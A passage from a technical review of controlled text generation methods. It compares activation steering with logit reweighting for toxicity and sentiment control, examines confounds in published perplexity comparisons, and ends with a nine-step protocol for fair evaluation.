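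Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 40%, 20% and 10%, and spreads the remaining 30% evenly over 300 others. With a top-p of 0.3, the sampler always takes the 40% token. If every step looked like this and the scoring model assigned the same probabilities, the text would have a perplexity of $1/0.4$, or 2.5. Pure sampling would draw one of the 300 rare tokens 30% of the time, and the perplexity would be 19.9. Changing only the sampling setting, with no control method applied, would therefore raise perplexity eightfold, a larger ratio than that between 8.9 and 49.9.

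Turner and colleagues also used a frequency penalty of 1.0, which lowers a token's logit by 1 for each time it has already appeared, while the PREADD runs had none, so only the steered text had this protection against repetition. One experiment used OpenAI's davinci-002 for scoring, and the other used the older davinci-001. The results table doesn't show these differences, but Turner and colleagues disclose them in their reproducibility statement and say that they fixed the settings before they began.

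PREADD's paper has a smaller version of the problem. Its table gives FUDGE a perplexity of 22.1, less than half that of unsteered OPT on the same prompts. Pei and colleagues warn in a note that this comes from top-k sampling. FUDGE needs it, so they sampled from the 100 most probable tokens, while every other method used pure sampling. Unsteered OPT with the same cut-off would probably score about as well.

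Sampling may also affect the toxicity scores. Unsteered OPT had a toxicity of 0.134 with narrow sampling, the same score PREADD-S got with pure sampling. Narrow sampling could have excluded some rare offensive words without any steering, although the random draw of prompts may also have contributed.

### Why the ratios don't settle it

Dividing by the right baseline removes the sixfold gap but doesn't make the two experiments equivalent. If the unsteered text is already full of odd words, the same amount of added damage produces a smaller percentage rise. Suppose a control replaces one token in ten with a token that has a probability of one in a thousand, and leaves the rest unchanged. A baseline perplexity of 8.9 would rise by 60%, to 14.3, while a baseline of 49.9 would rise by only 35%, to 67.3.

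Human ratings suggest that the PREADD baseline was noisy in this way. Pei and colleagues had people judge 400 continuations each from unsteered OPT and PREADD-S, using the 1,000 most toxic prompts in the dataset. The raters judged only 61.5% of the unsteered continuations fluent, compared with 56.5% for PREADD-S. The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the true loss could be anywhere from nothing to more than ten points. The raters also judged PREADD-S's text relevant to the prompt slightly more often (60.0% against 55.5%), while the embedding measure of relevance fell from 0.272 to 0.253.

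The bias can also favour activation addition. Suppose steering raises the total probability of nonsensical tokens from 2% to 6%. Pure sampling would produce one about every 17 tokens, but sampling with a top-p of 0.3 would almost never produce one, because other tokens fill the first 30%. The 55% rise therefore leaves out most of any damage steering did to improbable tokens, and the 4% rise may understate the damage PREADD did to ordinary ones. These figures don't show which error is larger. Running both methods under both sampling settings would answer that with a few thousand short texts.

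How much perplexity rises also depends on the strength of the intervention. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, activation addition cut toxicity by only 5% and raised perplexity by 6%. PREADD's figures come from a single strength setting, −1.

### Two apparent copying errors

Two entries in the mixed table don't match the paper they came from. Turner and colleagues list FUDGE's base model as GPT-2 medium and credit the figures to FUDGE's own paper. But the toxicity (0.128), perplexity (22.1) and relevance (0.329) are identical to those Pei and colleagues report for FUDGE on OPT, with a small OPT model as the classifier. FUDGE and activation addition therefore used the same base model but different sampling.

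The other error is in PREADD-D's relevance, which appears as 0.326 instead of the original 0.284. Someone probably read the wrong column, since 0.326 is PREADD-D's toxicity on the most toxic prompts. The higher figure makes PREADD-D seem to stay about as close to the prompt as activation addition, which scores 0.329. Relative to each method's own baseline, relevance fell by 11% for activation addition and by 6% for PREADD-D. Neither error changes the main conclusion much, but readers can check little of a copied row without opening the original.

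### Experiments that ran both families

Liu and colleagues provide a much better comparison because they ran all their methods on the same base model. They tested PPLM, which changes hidden states, against GeDi and DExperts, which change logits. They applied all three to GPT-2 Large, generated up to 20 tokens with a top-p of 0.9, and scored the results with GPT-2 XL. For toxicity, they generated 25 continuations per prompt and averaged the score of the most toxic one across prompts. For sentiment, they steered neutral prompts towards positive text.

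| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity, toxicity task | Positive continuations | Perplexity, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.527 | 25.5 | 50.0% | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 32.6 | 52.7% | 142.1 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 60.0 | 86.0% | 58.4 |
| DExperts (large experts) | 0.314 | 32.4 | 94.5% | 45.8 |

In the toxicity experiments, PPLM and DExperts have almost the same perplexity, so we can compare them at equal damage as measured by perplexity. DExperts reduced toxicity far more. People who compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts also rated DExperts less toxic than PPLM, and as fluent as unsteered GPT-2. GeDi and DExperts both reweight logits, but their perplexities differ by a factor of almost two, so the choice of method within a family can matter a great deal.

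The experiment doesn't show that logit reweighting is better in general. PPLM dates from 2019, and it was so slow that Liu and colleagues ran it on only 1,000 of the 10,000 toxicity prompts. They chose the strength of DExperts after looking at its trade-off between toxicity and fluency, but ran GeDi at its recommended settings. In the AURA experiments on GPT-2-XL, described earlier, steering instead did slightly better than DExperts on both toxicity and perplexity. Two old models and a handful of settings are too few to establish which result is typical.

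The toxicity figures are also on a different scale from those in the OPT experiments. GPT-2's 0.527 is based on the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt, which is much higher than an average like OPT's 0.152. GPT-2 wrote at least one clearly toxic continuation for 52% of prompts, but if all prompts carried the same risk, that would happen when only 2.9% of single continuations were toxic. It would be wrong to conclude from the two figures that GPT-2 was more than three times as toxic as OPT.

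### A method that fits both families

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, compare their method, LM-Steer, with DExperts. LM-Steer learns a matrix $A$ and uses it to change the vector $e_v$ that turns the last hidden state $h$ into the logit of token $v$. With strength $\epsilon$, the new logit is

$$h^\top(e_v+\epsilon A e_v)=h^\top e_v+\epsilon\,h^\top A e_v=(h+\epsilon A^\top h)^\top e_v.$$

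The middle expression is logit reweighting with a context-dependent score, $h^\top A e_v$. The last is hidden-state steering just before the unembedding matrix, with a shift that depends on the current state. Because LM-Steer fits both descriptions, a win over DExperts would not be evidence that either family is better than the other.

The comparison also uses copied baseline results. Those for PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and unsteered GPT-2 match the results from the DExperts experiments, but Han and colleagues list different model sizes. They give the smallest DExperts system 117 million parameters, which is the size of its experts, but the model it controlled was GPT-2 Large, with 762 million. The smallest LM-Steer system does control a 117-million-parameter model, so the two rows wrongly appear to compare controlled models of the same size.

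The perplexities may not be comparable either. Han and colleagues name GPT-2 Large as their scoring model, while the copied figures come from GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 Large is also the base model of the largest LM-Steer system, so it scores text from its own steered version. That system's perplexity of 28.3 is lower than DExperts' 32.4, but the change of scoring model could account for some or all of the gap.

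Four students also compared text from LM-Steer and DExperts on 50 examples. They judged LM-Steer less toxic in 24.0% of comparisons and DExperts less toxic in 19.5%, with ties in the rest. Han and colleagues call LM-Steer significantly less toxic. But if all four students rated every example, the standard error of the 4.5-point gap is about 4.7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. LM-Steer's lead in staying on topic, 32.0% against 11.5%, is much less likely to be due to chance.

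A more useful comparison in the same paper is with a soft blacklist, which learns one fixed logit change for each token and applies it in every context. Han and colleagues ran the soft blacklist themselves on a model of the same size. The sentiment figures in the table are for neutral prompts.

| Task | Method | Target effect | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| less toxic | LM-Steer | toxicity 0.249 | 28.3 | 0.84 |
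| less toxic | soft blacklist | toxicity 0.270 | 18.3 | 0.81 |
| more positive | LM-Steer | 90.7% positive | 41.2 | 0.78 |
| more positive | soft blacklist | 86.4% positive | 99.5 | 0.76 |
| more negative | LM-Steer | 8.0% positive | 57.7 | 0.78 |
| more negative | soft blacklist | 14.3% positive | 51.0 | 0.70 |

LM-Steer had the stronger effect on all three tasks, but it had lower perplexity only when making text more positive. On the other two, the soft blacklist had lower perplexity but also less varied wording and a weaker effect, so its lower perplexity could reflect blander text or just a weaker intervention. Making the scores depend on context probably helps, but these figures don't show how much damage it avoids when both methods have the same effect.

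### Comparisons that leave one family out

Newer studies control more of the conditions but usually test only steering. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) trains a linear classifier for each layer to recognise a given kind of text, such as toxic text. It moves a hidden state only when the state crosses the classifier's limit, and then by the shortest distance that brings it back. The paper compares this method with activation addition and Linear AcT on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. All runs used top-p 0.3, temperature 1 and repetition penalty 1.2, and a separate Qwen model computed the perplexities.

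This removes most of the confounds in the OPT table, but only for comparisons between steering methods. Cheng and Amo Alonso mention that FUDGE takes more computation, but they don't include it in their main comparison. They also plot each method at its best setting, so the methods aren't matched on target effect. The prompting baseline uses instruction-tuned versions of the three models, so comparing it with steering changes both the model and the method.

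Other methods combine the two families. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) builds on RE-Control, which trains a small network to predict a response's final reward from the model's internal state. At each token, RE-Control follows that network's gradient to make two changes. One applies just before the next token is chosen and so acts as a logit bias. The other alters the state that the model carries forward, which is steering. As with PPLM, any damage could come from either change.

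Ashrafi and colleagues compare Pref-CTRL, their version of RE-Control, with the original, fine-tuning, best-of-$N$ sampling and the conditional steering method CAST. None of these is a pure logit method such as ARGS or controlled decoding, although those methods also aim to raise a reward. The result against CAST depends on the judge. A DeepSeek model preferred Pref-CTRL's answers to the human-written reference 84.3% of the time and CAST's 79.9%, while Llama and GPT judges put CAST ahead by about one percentage point or less.

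The largest recent benchmark has the same gap. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests six kinds of steering, along with prompting and a no-control baseline, on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. It measures both the target effect and performance on the model's task. On Llama, for example, the steering method that shortened reasoning most cut its length by 23%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt cut the length by 30% and left accuracy at 47.2%.

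No method in the benchmark works on the logits, although some of its tasks suit logit reweighting well, such as answering without commas and answering entirely in lower case. The best steering method averaged between 28% and 39% across five such tasks, depending on the model, while prompting averaged 90% to 96%. Banning every token that contains a comma would guarantee success on the comma task. It is not known how much worse the ban would make the sentences, but Cai and colleagues already have a judge that checks whether answers are coherent and address the request.

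### A replication with an added safeguard

Even a comparison between one method and its own baseline can mix the effects of two interventions. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the DExperts toxicity test on the smallest GPT-2. The share of continuations below the toxicity threshold rose from 95.8% to 100%. Because early DExperts runs had produced repetitive text, the researchers lowered the method's strength from 2.0 to 1.5 and added a repetition penalty of 1.2. They describe the generation settings as identical to the baseline's, but their list of baseline settings doesn't include a repetition penalty.

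Some of the drop in toxicity could therefore come from the penalty, although DExperts probably accounts for most of it. The bigger problem is that the repetition they saw was collateral damage, which the reported runs don't show. They conclude that quality stayed acceptable but report no perplexity or other measure of quality.

Surana and colleagues measure running time, which most papers on control omit. A continuation took about 0.2 seconds without DExperts and 2.0 seconds with it. Running three models of equal size one after another should take about three times as long, so much of the tenfold slowdown probably comes from their implementation. On a second dataset, of subtler hate speech, the time rose to 3.2 seconds. They suggest that difficult prompts slow the method down, but they had also raised the length limit from 20 tokens to 30, which alone would raise the time to 3.0 seconds.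 On that dataset, 98.5% of continuations were safe, but there was no unsteered run for comparison, so it is unclear whether DExperts had become less effective or the prompts were harder.

### A protocol for comparing the families

Researchers can compare the two families fairly with existing methods by running both under the same conditions in one experiment. For example, they could test a steering vector against a set of token scores, both meant to make answers less toxic.

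1. **One model and one set of examples.** Both methods control the same version of the same open-weight model, with the same prompt format, and learn from the same labelled texts. This removes differences in the base model, such as those hidden by the LM-Steer table. It also removes differences in training data, which were large in the OPT comparison, where activation addition needs as little as one pair of prompts and FUDGE's classifier learned from almost all of RealToxicityPrompts.

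2. **Identical sampling.** Every run uses the same temperature, cut-off and length limit, including the unsteered run. If FUDGE needs a cut-off at 100 tokens, then everything gets one. Repeating the whole test with pure sampling and with a narrow top-p would show damage to improbable tokens in one case and loops in the other. This removes the confound that probably did most to separate 8.9 from 49.9.

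3. **Paired prompts.** Each method continues every prompt the same number of times, and the researchers compare results prompt by prompt. Unsteered OPT's toxicity was 0.152 on random prompts and 0.375 on the most toxic ones, so even a slightly different mixture could swamp the effect of a control. Pairing removes that source of error.

4. **Matched target effect.** Using one toxicity classifier throughout, the researchers match the two methods' effects on development prompts, then check on the test prompts that the effects still match. Otherwise a method could look harmless simply because it did less.

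5. **Separate target and unrelated prompts.** Cheng and Amo Alonso offer a good model, since half of their toxicity prompts had led the unsteered model to write something toxic and half hadn't. Damage on the second half can't be excused as part of the target effect. The unsteered model has to write a fresh continuation for the actual comparison, though. If a prompt leads to toxic text 30% of the time and enters the test because its first continuation was toxic, a second attempt will be harmless 70% of the time with no control at all.

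6. **Several measures of damage.** A third model computes perplexity, and the researchers also measure repetition, the share of collapsed answers, accuracy, calibration and changes in other behaviours. People rate a random sample without knowing which method wrote it. This prevents the blind spot of one measure from deciding the result. The benchmark runs must steer the same token positions as normal use does.

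7. **Safeguards tested separately.** Repetition penalties, norm restoration and cut-offs each get the four-run test described earlier for repetition penalties, so that the control gets no credit for damage that a safeguard repairs. In the DExperts replication, this test would have shown how much the penalty contributed.

8. **Equal accounting of compute.** The researchers report time and memory per token on the same hardware, along with the cost of training. Ashrafi and colleagues, for instance, make 100 gradient updates to choose each push, while a fixed steering vector needs one addition. Best-of-$N$ sampling with the same time budget is a useful extra baseline. If it does as well, the advantage may come from the extra computation and not from where the method acts.

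9. **Uncertainty intervals.** Resampling the prompts many times gives an interval for the difference between the methods. If one method is right and the other wrong on 10% of questions, pinning down a difference in accuracy to within one point takes about 3,800 questions. The researchers should also train each vector and each scorer several times. Across three training runs of the medium-sized LM-Steer, the chance of toxic text averaged 0.059 with a standard deviation of 0.029, so a single lucky run could have looked twice as good as the average.
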